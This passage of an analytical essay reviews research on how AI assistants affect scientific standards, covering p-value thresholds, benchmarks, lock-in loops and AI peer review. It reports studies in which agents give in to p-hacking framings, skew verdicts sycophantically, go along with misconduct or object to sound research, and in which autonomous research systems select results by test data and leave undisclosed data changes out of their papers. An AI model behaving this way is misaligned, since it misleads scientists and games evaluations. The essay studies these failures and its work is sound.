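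But we can't infer from the 7% how often a model will follow the new rule. A model that always gave the most common answer would never follow it, but a model could also follow it nearly every time. Models predict text from the context, and a question that mentions a Registered Report resembles the papers and guidelines that take sample size seriously. The training text also includes textbooks, editorials and blog posts, and reformers have written many of these. Developers filter the text, repeat the parts they consider valuable, and then train the model further on human judgements.

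Still, old training text does seem to influence what agents do. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how a team had agents try to turn four machine-learning ideas into papers. Three attempts failed, and the team lists bias towards the training data as a recurring problem. Four attempts are too few to show how common this bias is.

### What a reward model learns from scientists

Bao and colleagues also show what happens when developers train on scientists' opinions. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one addressed, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses for it. They then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate some of the hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Each set covered how novel, feasible and likely to be true a hypothesis was, and how willing the scientist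 would be to adopt it.

The scientists were cautious. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as much on how probable it seemed to them as on how novel it seemed. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own.

The team trained a reward model on these ratings. Given two ideas rated by the same biologist, the biology version picked the one rated more novel 69% of the time, and the social science version scored 64%. Leading general-purpose reward models performed at about chance. As a rough comparison, conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time.

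So a developer can build a field's taste into a model, at least approximately, but it will be the taste scientists had when they filled in the survey, including their caution and their fondness for their own ideas. Bao and colleagues recognise this, and consider it feasible to capture "current taste" but much harder to capture the practice through which a community revises it. A reward model built on psychologists' reviews from 2008 would probably have given the study with 20 people per group a high score. One built on citations could be even more out of date, because a paper takes years to collect them.

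### When the published number is the right answer

Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an answer key, and try to improve the scores. For research tasks, the answer key is often what a published paper reported.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new analysis code for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The three best agents got the same sign as the original paper more than 85% of the time, and an estimate inside the original 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. Comparing an agent's results with the original ones is a sensible way to test whether it can reproduce a paper, but it would be a worse training target, because an agent that corrected a flaw in the original analysis would lose points.

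An answer key can also contain mistakes. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. One version had the wrong answer to a question on rheumatic fever, so the leading model lost a point until the next version corrected the error.

Software defaults are easier to overlook. Staudt (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, gave seven models survey data from 134 Swiss schoolchildren and asked whether knee pain was associated with riding a kick scooter. All seven chose a chi-squared test, the usual way to compare two yes-or-no variables. The three strongest models, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, reported a p-value of 0.07. R and Python gave 0.12 because they apply Yates' correction by default, which makes the test more cautious in small tables.

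Staudt marked the models down for not matching the software. That seems harsh, since statisticians have long disagreed about the correction and many consider it too cautious. Whether to apply it didn't matter much here, because neither p-value is below 0.05, but with slightly different data it could decide whether a result counts as significant. An assistant that did the arithmetic itself would then reach one conclusion and an assistant that ran the standard R command would reach the other, and the scientist might not know there had been a choice.

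### Documents and instructions

Retrieval and instructions are the quickest ways to change what an assistant does, but both are less dependable than they look.

Alizadeh et al. built a benchmark to test whether two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could reproduce social science findings from the original data and code. Both reproduced a large share of the findings. Adding the published paper to the agents' files improved their performance modestly but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. Presumably the agents could see the number they were expected to find, and a scientist who uploads a paper to explain her method gives an agent the paper's conclusions in the same way.

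Precise instructions can also fail. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were asked to pick out important genes from a table of results. The usual rule was to accept genes with a false discovery rate of up to 5%, so about one in twenty of the selected genes should be a false alarm. A second prompt asked for genes between 5% and 10% instead. The experimenters compared each model's list with one from a standard statistics package, on a scale from 0 (no genes in common) to 1 (identical lists). ChatGPT scored 0.47, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0.

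Each model returned the same list every time the experimenters repeated the request. Repeating a question is a common way to check an AI's answer, and here it would have made a wrong answer look reliable. An assistant that writes and runs code should do much better, since a few lines of code could apply either rule perfectly, but many scientists paste a table into a chat window instead.

### 0.049 and 0.051

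The most direct test of how models treat the 5% threshold is now mostly of historical interest because it used models from 2024. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) asked 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude three questions that human researchers had gotten wrong in earlier studies. "Dichotomania" is the habit of treating results on either side of a threshold as different in kind. They ran 100 trials for each combination of version, wording and p-value.

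One question described cancer patients who lived 8.2 months on average in one group and 7.5 months in the other, and asked which group had lived longer. The answer doesn't depend on the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. Most models did reasonably well when the answer options began by saying they concerned only the people in the study. Without that reminder, the models did considerably worse, and several, including ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right answer more often when the p-value was 0.049 than when it was 0.051.

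The other two questions were about a drug trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The models had to say which drug would give a new patient the better chance of recovery, and which one they would recommend. If nothing else is known about the drugs, a Bayesian can estimate the probability that A is better as 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% for a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% for 0.051. The answer should therefore hardly change between the two. But on the prediction question, every version of ChatGPT and most of the other models changed their answers at the 0.05 threshold. The recommendations were better, though still uneven.

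McShane and colleagues then added the American Statistical Association's six principles to the prompt, including the warning against basing conclusions only on a p-value threshold. This didn't help and arguably made matters worse. They suspect that the many references to p-values and thresholds led the models to give them more weight. In early 2025 they also tried o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, and it showed the same jump at 0.05 on both drug questions.

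The question about survival has one right answer, so the failures there were plain mistakes. The prediction question is more debatable. A statistician such as Mayo, who defends thresholds, could fix the level at 5% in advance and then reasonably say that a p-value of 0.051 leaves the matter undecided. The models were following common practice on that question, while McShane and colleagues wanted the reformers' standard. Still, pasting the stated standard into the prompt didn't shift the models, which is striking.

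Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the models of 2026. The closest is Staudt's scooter study, in which all seven models used the 5% level. Gemini and Claude also warned that few of the children didn't ride scooters, which is better than only saying "not significant". But the study used one dataset, and its p-value was too far from 0.05 to show whether the models' answers would still change abruptly at that threshold. It would be surprising if today's best models got the survival question wrong, but it is much less certain that they have stopped treating 0.05 as a sharp cutoff.

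### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

An assistant can also pass on a standard through what it doesn't suggest. Bao and colleagues checked how often the models in their survey proposed a null hypothesis, an explicit claim that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Their abstract says that no model does so spontaneously, but the detailed results show only that each of the 26 models did so even less often than human authors, who rarely do. This was also true of two "deep research" systems, at least one of which could search the web.

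Bao and colleagues blame the training text. It contains few null results because few are published, a shortage that Briggs and colleagues measured in political science. It also lacks many failed experiments, which are recorded only in notebooks or remembered by the people who ran them.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because each model had to propose an answer to a scientific puzzle, and "these two things are unrelated" is seldom a satisfying answer. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the comparison with human authors is fair in one respect, since they had been working on the same puzzles.

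Bao and colleagues also looked for effects on the literature itself, in 39 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that reported no null findings had been falling, plausibly because of the replication reforms. It rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where researchers use more AI. The team concludes that language models are suppressing null results. The timing fits, but medicine changed in other ways after 2022, as pandemic research wound down, and a comparison of only two fields is weak evidence. The trend is therefore weaker evidence of assistants' effects than the survey is of their behavior.

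### What happens when the user wants a result

So far the users have been neutral. The psychologist with a p-value of 0.08 and a thesis due in June is not.

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of pressure in 640 sessions, using four published studies with null or near-null results. An honest analysis of these studies should find little or nothing, so a strong result is a warning sign. The AI systems refused explicit requests to manipulate the analysis, but they did not always refuse when a user framed the same aim differently. They were better at recognising p-hacking when it was named than when they had to infer it from the request.

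The framing of a prompt can also change an agent's conclusion while the analysis stays the same. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post, summarises two papers by Alizadeh and co-authors. In one, a prompt that leaned towards confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on findings that could be reproduced from 62% to 74%, but lowered it from 90% to 60% on those that could not. This is what one would expect if the agent had simply become more inclined to judge findings reproducible. In the other paper, a similar framing raised the share of verdicts in favour of a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agent used the same statistics but left a decision rule out of its report and emphasised different results.

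A misleading summary of results may be harder for a scientist to catch than bad statistics, because the summary can still mislead when she reruns the code and gets the same numbers.

Models differ in how they respond to explicit requests for help with fraud. Gibney (2026) reports in *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* that some were willing to help and that Claude resisted more than the others. These models learned from broadly similar text, so some of the difference probably comes from what their developers did after pretraining.

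An assistant can also be too suspicious. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 18 misconduct scenarios, such as removing samples that don't support the hypothesis, with a legitimate version that differs in a crucial detail. In one, the lab notebook records that the samples were contaminated. The study tested 18 model variants, including versions of GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on both kinds of scenario, with and without pressure from the institution.

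The average score was 75 out of 100 without pressure and 67 with it. The kind of pressure made a difference:

| | Misconduct scenarios | Legitimate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 75 | 75 |
| Impersonal alerts about productivity or review | 74 | 61 |
| Direct appeals from a senior colleague | 69 | 65 |

Direct appeals led more models to go along with misconduct. Impersonal alerts hardly changed how models responded in the misconduct scenarios, but made them more likely to object to sound research. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering did reliably better.

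Tripathi and colleagues summarise this as failure in about one in three decisions under the heaviest pressure. That figure should be read with care, because a third of the score came from picking the correct label for each scenario out of 19 options, which the models managed only about 57% of the time on average. A research assistant rarely has to name the type of misconduct, but it does have to tell whether excluding data is justified or merely convenient. Results on the legitimate scenarios suggest that models often judge this by surface features, such as the fact that someone wants to drop data.

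### Systems that run the whole study

An autonomous research system makes hundreds of choices that no user asks about. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They had the systems develop machine-learning methods to solve a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, which they invented so that it could not have appeared in the training data.

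Their clearest finding concerns test data. Machine-learning researchers set some data aside, develop and choose their methods without it, and use it once at the end to see how well the chosen method works. Choosing whichever method does best on the test data defeats the purpose, much like p-hacking. To test whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave each one sets of five candidate projects to choose from. At first, the candidate with the best training and validation results also had the best test results. Then they reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored the test data would have kept making the same choices.

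| | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best candidate, original results | 78.5% | 82% |
| Chose the same candidate, test results reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst candidate, original results | 1% | 0% |
| Chose the same candidate, test results reversed | 10% | 49% |

In some runs, both systems also used only part of the data provided or generated new data, and they didn't always disclose this in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method properly tested on them should have scored at most about 80% or 70%, respectively. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100%.

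Some choices seem to have had no scientific reason. Told to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 picked datasets from all levels of difficulty when the list didn't include earlier scores. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its picks from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

*Science* reported the work in May 2026, when Nihar Shah presented it at a conference on research integrity. The opening of the story, which Library Learning Space (2026) reprinted, says that the systems made up data and p-hacked. That is accurate about the undisclosed data and the choice of results, but it omits that Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported whichever measure of success looked best.

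NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* includes replies from people who build these systems. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already come with warnings about human oversight. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who works on AI scientists, said nobody was advocating publishing the systems' output as it is. But a researcher who uses such a system to save time is not very likely to read every step.

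Both systems score their own candidate projects and continue with the winner. They favored good test results because their designers gave the scoring step access to those results. The designers could fix much of this by hiding the results until the end. So the standard a system follows can come from the design of the software around the model, and a better model wouldn't necessarily remove the problem.

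Luo and colleagues had another AI model look for these faults. It was right 51% of the time from the finished paper alone, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the code and the log of everything the system had done. Developers have started to build this kind of check into their products. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system with audit agents that compare claims with the record of the work. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the audits worked better on that system's records than on those of two other systems.

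### Knowing a rule and applying it

Some of these failures occur because the model never learned the current standard or learned an old one. In others, the model can state the standard but doesn't act on it. Newer training data or a search can supply the missing standard in the first case, but the second needs a different remedy because the model already knows the standard.

By late 2026, knowledge is probably the smaller problem for written standards. On AusClinBench, GPT-6 Astra Pro gave the current answer to 127 of 137 questions about Australian clinical policy (92.7%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%). A model that mostly repeated the practice of past decades would not score that high. Ten wrong answers are still too many for a hospital, and clinical policy is a favourable case because health authorities publish it in official documents.

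Assistants are less reliable at applying standards. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from a published study of 7,802 patients with an eye disease. In the nine runs where Claude had to write its own analysis plan, it always chose the right statistical framework. But a good plan didn't predict correct code. Claude often made the same mistake in separate runs with the same setup, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed it. Of 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory and two contained errors that could matter to a doctor.

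A model can also apparently do the right thing without being able to name the rule. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, models that mislabelled a scenario did at least as well on the practical decisions about its data as models that labelled it correctly, scoring 86 against 79. An exam on research ethics would therefore be a poor way to choose an assistant.

Superseded findings, such as the link between candidate genes and depression, need both kinds of test. A current model may well describe the refutation correctly if someone asks about the serotonin transporter gene by name. A harder test would be to give it a new dataset of 300 patients in which a variant of that gene has a p-value of 0.03, and ask it to draft the results section. An assistant that had only memorised the refutation might report the finding as a success, while one that could apply the lesson would ask how many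 variants the researchers had tested and point out that 300 people are far too few.

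## Could widespread use of the same assistants fix today's standards in place?

A psychologist who takes outdated advice from an assistant ends up with one weak study. If thousands of psychologists take the same advice, groups of 20 participants remain the norm. Developers then train the next assistant on those papers, which give it even more examples of groups of 20 to learn from. This would be entrenchment, which makes a standard harder to change. In the extreme case, called lock-in, contrary evidence no longer has any effect on the community.

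Many feedback loops fade out by themselves, though. Whether this one does depends on how much of a view remains each time it passes from the users to the AI and back.

### An echo that counts as evidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop fades and when it grows. Their model has one AI and N − 1 users, who all want to know the same number, such as the average benefit of the writing exercise. Each round has four steps:

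1. Each user takes a new measurement, which contains some random error, and adds it to her earlier ones.
2. She combines her own estimate with the AI's latest one. The more confident estimate counts for more, but she first multiplies the AI's confidence by a weight, λ₂, which expresses how far she trusts it.
3. The AI combines all the users' estimates in the same way, multiplying each user's confidence by a weight, λ₁. This stands for the training through which a model picks up its users' views.
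4. The AI announces its new estimate, and the next round begins.

The user mistakenly treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although that estimate is partly based on her own. Developers make the reverse mistake when they train on users' judgements as if the AI had not helped to form them.

Suppose there are 100 users and one AI (N = 101), and both weights are 0.2. After the first round, each user has one measurement's worth of confidence. The AI gains 100 × 0.2 = 20 measurements' worth from the users, and each user then gains 0.2 × 20 = 4 from the AI. Each further pass from the users to the AI and back multiplies this by 4, giving 16, then 64, then 256. By then, each user gives the recycled first-round information the weight of 256 measurements, although the whole group took only 100 in that round.

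Each round trip multiplies the echo by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that if this product is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value and grow ever more confident in it. The earliest measurements have had the most time to echo, so new measurements never correct their errors. If the product is 1 or less, the group finds the truth. With 100 users the product is 100 × λ₁ × λ₂, so weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, even though each side is then discounting the other's confidence almost tenfold.

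With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. This assumes that the weights stay the same as the group grows, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. An AI that averaged its users' confidence, instead of adding it up, would have a λ₁ of 1/(N − 1). The product would then equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

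### Simulated and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also used language models to simulate the loop. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert that summarized everyone's opinions for the group, and the simulated people then reconsidered their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the expert and received no evidence about the topic, so they had little else on which to base their opinions.

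Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 real users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They arranged the ideas in the users' messages in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how widely the ideas were spread across the tree, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and it should start falling faster whenever users get a new version of the model trained on more recent human data.

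The evidence supported the second prediction better than the first. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three version changes with data. Over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the count included every topic, it fell for both. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some users were finding more uses for a chatbot, which would increase diversity. They also followed the heaviest users individually. All six measures showed declines after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the declines happened.

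This evidence is also about something other than research. People's questions about religion could become more alike while psychologists still disagreed about sample sizes.

### What the model leaves out

Scientists talk to one another all the time, but the users in this model never do. Adding conversation wouldn't help by itself, because the proof covers any pattern of trust and every extra link gives an opinion another way back to its source. Conversation helps when people ask where a claim came from. A psychologist who learns that three colleagues all got their sample size from the same chatbot can count their advice once instead of three times.

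The users also skip an easy check. Each has a record of her own measurements, whose average keeps approaching the truth even while the shared belief goes wrong. If she set the AI aside and compared that average with the shared belief, she would notice the gap. Replications make this comparison for a whole field, as large genome-wide studies did for the candidate genes. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking as one of the forces that work against lock-in, along with AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, but they leave open how strong these forces are.

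The biggest difference is that a standard usually isn't an estimate of anything. No measurement could show that the right significance threshold is 4.3%. Psychologists can use the 5% level without believing in it, as long as they expect reviewers to ask for it. A norm like this can survive without anyone holding a false belief, and it can change quickly if the leading journals announce a different rule. The model applies better to the facts people cite for and against a norm, such as how often studies with 20 people per group replicate. If a loop distorted those facts, reformers would lose their best arguments.

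### More papers on fewer topics?

Another sign of entrenchment would be science becoming less varied as researchers adopt AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers.

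As a group, though, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest member. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers work on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

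The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. Most of the AI was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, not chatbots. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Their best explanation is that AI draws researchers towards topics with plenty of data. If so, an AI system that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect, and there is a good example. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had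 one. Everyone was using the same tool, and the field became broader. (Early-stage drug development has not followed so far.)

Studies of the years since chatbots came into wide use don't show a general narrowing of research topics either. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. In computer science it has fallen at a nearly constant rate as researchers crowd into deep learning and generative AI. It also seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, faster after 2022, but much of that decline disappeared when the analysis excluded 105 stock phrases. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that papers have spread over more topics since 2022 and that scientists move into new fields more often, but its design can't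 show whether language models are the reason.

Topics are only a rough guide to standards. A hundred laboratories could study a hundred different diseases and all use the same poor test. The stock phrases in health research may be more relevant to standards, because a shared format is closer to a shared standard than a shared topic is. The phrases could come from reporting guidelines, which reformers want people to follow, or from chatbots.

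### When a shared tool narrows the search

Simulations can test what would have happened to the same community without AI, which real data can't. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) simulated a community of 100 researchers. Each researcher's approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices about methods, tools and beliefs, and the value of each choice depends on five others. A researcher who improves her approach one choice at a time can therefore get stuck with one that any single change would make worse, even though a quite different combination would be better.

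In each round, a researcher either copies a more successful colleague, tries one random change, or consults an AI. O'Brien and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, shared and tailored. The shared AI passes on four of the choices made by one of the ten most successful researchers. The tailored AI tries all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommends the one that works best with the rest of the approach of the researcher consulting it.

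The community with the shared AI progressed quickly at first, then settled on a mediocre approach because its members had become alike too soon and nobody was still exploring alternatives. The community with the tailored AI did best of all when researchers consulted the AI a quarter of the times they would otherwise have copied a colleague. When they consulted it three-quarters of those times, even the tailored AI led them to settle too early, and a mixed community in which half of the researchers had no AI did best. When researchers consulted the AI instead of running their own experiments, the community with the shared AI always came last.

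The case for tailoring therefore depends on how heavily people use it and on what tailoring means. The AI in this model works out what would improve each researcher's project, whereas a chatbot can also be tailored by remembering what its user likes to hear. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, giving each user a private AI makes N equal to 2, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1. This condition is much harder to meet than the one for a large group, but a devoted user and a chatbot trained to agree with her might meet it.

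O'Brien and colleagues assume that every approach has a fixed value that researchers can see. Real communities argue about what counts as success, and an early consensus on that could be harder to undo. Still, the mixed community suggests an easy precaution, which is to make sure some competent people keep working without the tool.

### Do AI analysts all work alike?

The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that give many AI agents the same data and question. The results appear to conflict. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) and *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) both report wide variation, while *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) finds that AI keeps to a narrow set of analyses. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that fears of uniformity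 are exaggerated.

| Study | AI analysts | Task | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | 4,946 runs of four models, with five different prompts | Three hypotheses, with the quantity to estimate fixed in advance | None under the same rules |
| Gao and Xiao | 150 runs of two Claude models | Six trends in the trading of a stock-market fund | An earlier study with other data |
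| Huang and colleagues | 158 runs of GPT-5.2 | Six trends in the trading of futures | 164 teams with the same data |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex | Whether immigration reduces support for social policy | 20 teams with the same data |

Part of the variation comes from vague questions. Gao and Xiao asked whether a fund's trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5%. Both answers were right, because the fund's price had roughly doubled. Within each group, the estimates were nearly identical.

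The same 150 agents all estimated trends by fitting a line through time, whereas 58% of teams in the earlier human study averaged the changes from one period to the next. An example in the agents' instructions may have influenced this choice, but Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 also tended to fit a line. On five of their six questions, the 10th-to-90th percentile range of estimates was narrower for the AI runs than for the human teams.

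Some of the variation among the human estimates was not worth preserving. One team estimated that a measure of clients' trading costs had changed by about minus six million per cent a year. But on the more complicated questions, the AI estimates centred on different values from the human ones, as well as varying less.

Huang and colleagues had to keep their data confidential, so GPT-5.2 wrote its code using only a description of the data. That could explain why it rarely removed extreme values, since an analyst who can't look at the data won't notice strange values. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because 85% of Gao and Xiao's agents also kept extreme values, even though they could explore their data freely.

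Alizadeh and colleagues instead measured variety by counting methods. A Claude Code run tested about 53 statistical models on average, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. But Claude Code's runs resembled one another in being exhaustive. All 20 of its plans included a multilevel model, a common way to handle people grouped within countries, while only half of the human plans did. If every analyst tries everything on the same long list, each report contains plenty of variety, but the reports differ much less from one another. The comparison of plans is also uneven, because the typical human plan was 151 words long and Claude Code's was over 1,000, so Claude Code had far more room to mention methods.

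The agents varied less than the human teams in which countries they chose. Nearly all the agents chose between 17 and 22 rich democracies. The human teams made several different choices, and a fifth of them included Eastern Europe. A claim about immigration could easily depend on which countries are included, and a reader who saw 40 AI analyses agree might not realise that almost all of them had left out the same countries.

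Bertran and colleagues found the most disagreement about conclusions, but they had tried to elicit it by using four models, turning up the randomness, and telling some agents to be sceptical and others to seek confirmation. Among analyses that passed an automated check for serious errors, the share supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking prompts, depending on the dataset. In a study of programmers' working times, for example, the confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers much more often, which is defensible but can inflate an effect.

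The four studies are therefore compatible. AI analysts diverge when the question is vague or the prompts differ, but they share certain defaults that human researchers would dispute. Widespread use of the same assistants could entrench those defaults.

### Different methods, same verdict

Variety of method also does little good if everyone interprets the results in the same way. In the example mentioned earlier, Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to choose, from defensible analyses, the results that best fitted the hypothesis. This prompt raised the share of favourable verdicts from 10% to 90%, but the share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%.

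The instruction mostly changed what Claude Code planned to count as support. Without it, 11 of 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring at least four of six results to be significant. With it, only eight did, and at least ten of the other 12 runs favoured the hypothesis. The same instruction had little effect on Codex, whose favourable verdicts rose from three to five. Merely telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis had little clear effect on either.

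So a prompt that many laboratories share could matter as much as a shared model. If researchers used a popular template to ask for "the strongest support for our hypothesis", they might run quite different analyses and still all report success. If the template instead required the agent to write down its decision rule first, readers could check whether the agent had followed it. These results come from small groups of runs on one question, and the difference between Claude Code and Codex shows that generalising from either is unsafe.

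### A century of 5% without AI

Scientific standards can become entrenched without AI. The 5% significance level had lasted nearly a hundred years before language models could recommend it. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes the usual causes. Graduate students spend years mastering the existing methods and are reluctant to let that work go to waste. Reviewers trained in one method judge competing methods harshly, and funders prefer projects that look feasible, which favours familiar tools.

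Mabrok goes further and argues that much of today's science is stuck in second-best frameworks. That is hard to establish without a better framework for comparison. But the account of ordinary inertia is convincing, so even if the 5% level survived until 2040, that would not prove AI had preserved it. One would have to show that it lasted longer than it would have without AI, or that fields with more AI users changed less.

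Reforms have often begun with people who worked differently from everyone else, so the history is less reassuring than it looks. Mabrok recounts how British and German researchers disagreed about why wings produce lift. The Cambridge school wanted mathematically exact solutions and dismissed a theory that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester had proposed in 1894. The Göttingen school developed a similar theory, accepting rougher approximations that gave engineers workable predictions. The British eventually adopted the German theory. Mabrok tells this as a story about war and power, but it also illustrates Kuhn's point that disagreement over standards is useful. If both schools had relied on one assistant that favoured exact solutions, the Göttingen school might not have developed its theory.

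AI assistants could also add to the inertia that scientific communities already have. A young researcher who would once have learned an unusual method from an eccentric supervisor may now ask a chatbot and get the usual one. AI reviewers that favor the same methods could further discourage unusual ones.

### One update for everyone

Entrenchment by AI differs from the older kind in that a developer can reverse it in a day. Persuading psychologists to plan larger samples took years of editorials, failed replications and new journal policies. A developer who trained a popular model to ask about statistical power before approving any study plan could reach many of the same people with one release. Most of them would not have to read an editorial or even know there had been a debate.

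Gao and Xiao's results suggest how sudden such changes could be. To judge whether a market is efficient, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured autocorrelation, which is how well one price movement predicts the next. All the agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio instead. If a community of researchers delegated this choice and then switched from Sonnet to Opus, its usual method would change almost completely without anyone arguing that the new method was better.

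Examples can have the same effect as a new model. Gao and Xiao first gave each agent written criticism from two AI reviewers. Many agents revised their work, but in different directions, so on average their estimates came no closer together. Then the agents saw the five highest-rated reports. Afterward, 96% of them made a special allowance for the unusual years 2020 and 2022 when estimating volatility, up from 1%. For some measures, the range of estimates shrank by 80% to 99%.

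The agents copied the five example reports without much regard to whether the examples suited the question. The reports disagreed about how to measure trading volume, yet 91% of the agents changed their measure. Seventy-eight switched from dollars to shares, and 41 switched from shares to dollars. Five good examples could spread a better practice faster than any guideline, but a fad would presumably spread as easily as a reform.

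Laboratories all making the same mistake is therefore a more immediate danger than today's standards becoming permanent. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each have a 10% chance of adopting a bad method. If they choose independently, about 100 will adopt it, and their results will clash with those of the other 900. If they all follow one assistant that has a 10% chance of recommending the bad method, the expected number adopting it is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that none of them will and a 10% chance that all of them will. If they all adopt it, no laboratory will be using another method whose results might reveal the mistake.

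## What happens to standards when AI also reviews the papers?

A laboratory that avoids a popular bad method still has to get its results past reviewers. A field enforces its standards through peer review, in which a few researchers read a manuscript, list its faults and advise the journal to accept it, ask for changes or reject it. Psychologists will stop running experiments with 20 people per group if reviewers stop accepting them, whatever their assistants suggest, but a new guideline will change little if reviewers go on accepting them. An AI reviewer trained on a field's past review decisions could therefore hold the field to the standards behind those decisions.

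### Learning from past decisions

The simplest automated reviewer is a general-purpose model given the journal's review form. Developers can also train a model further on old reviews. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) mentions OpenReviewer, a small language model trained on 79,000 reviews.

Developers often score AI reviewers by how well they agree with human reviewers, which is easy to measure. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, for example, predicted a conference's recent decisions with 66% balanced accuracy, about as well as people did. But this scoring could penalize an AI reviewer for catching a mistake that the human reviewers missed. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models can anticipate the research a community goes on to pursue, distinguishes this kind of agreement from scientific merit. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues for a different test, in which developers put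 errors into papers and count how many the reviewer finds.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to show how an AI reviewer's preference for papers that agree with it could distort a literature. Suppose 100 teams study a yes-or-no question, 80 get the right answer, and the reviewer has learned the wrong one. It accepts the 20 papers that agree with it and each of the others with probability r. If r is 50%, 40 correct papers get through and outnumber the wrong ones. If r is 20%, only 16 do, and most of the published papers are wrong even though most of the research was right.

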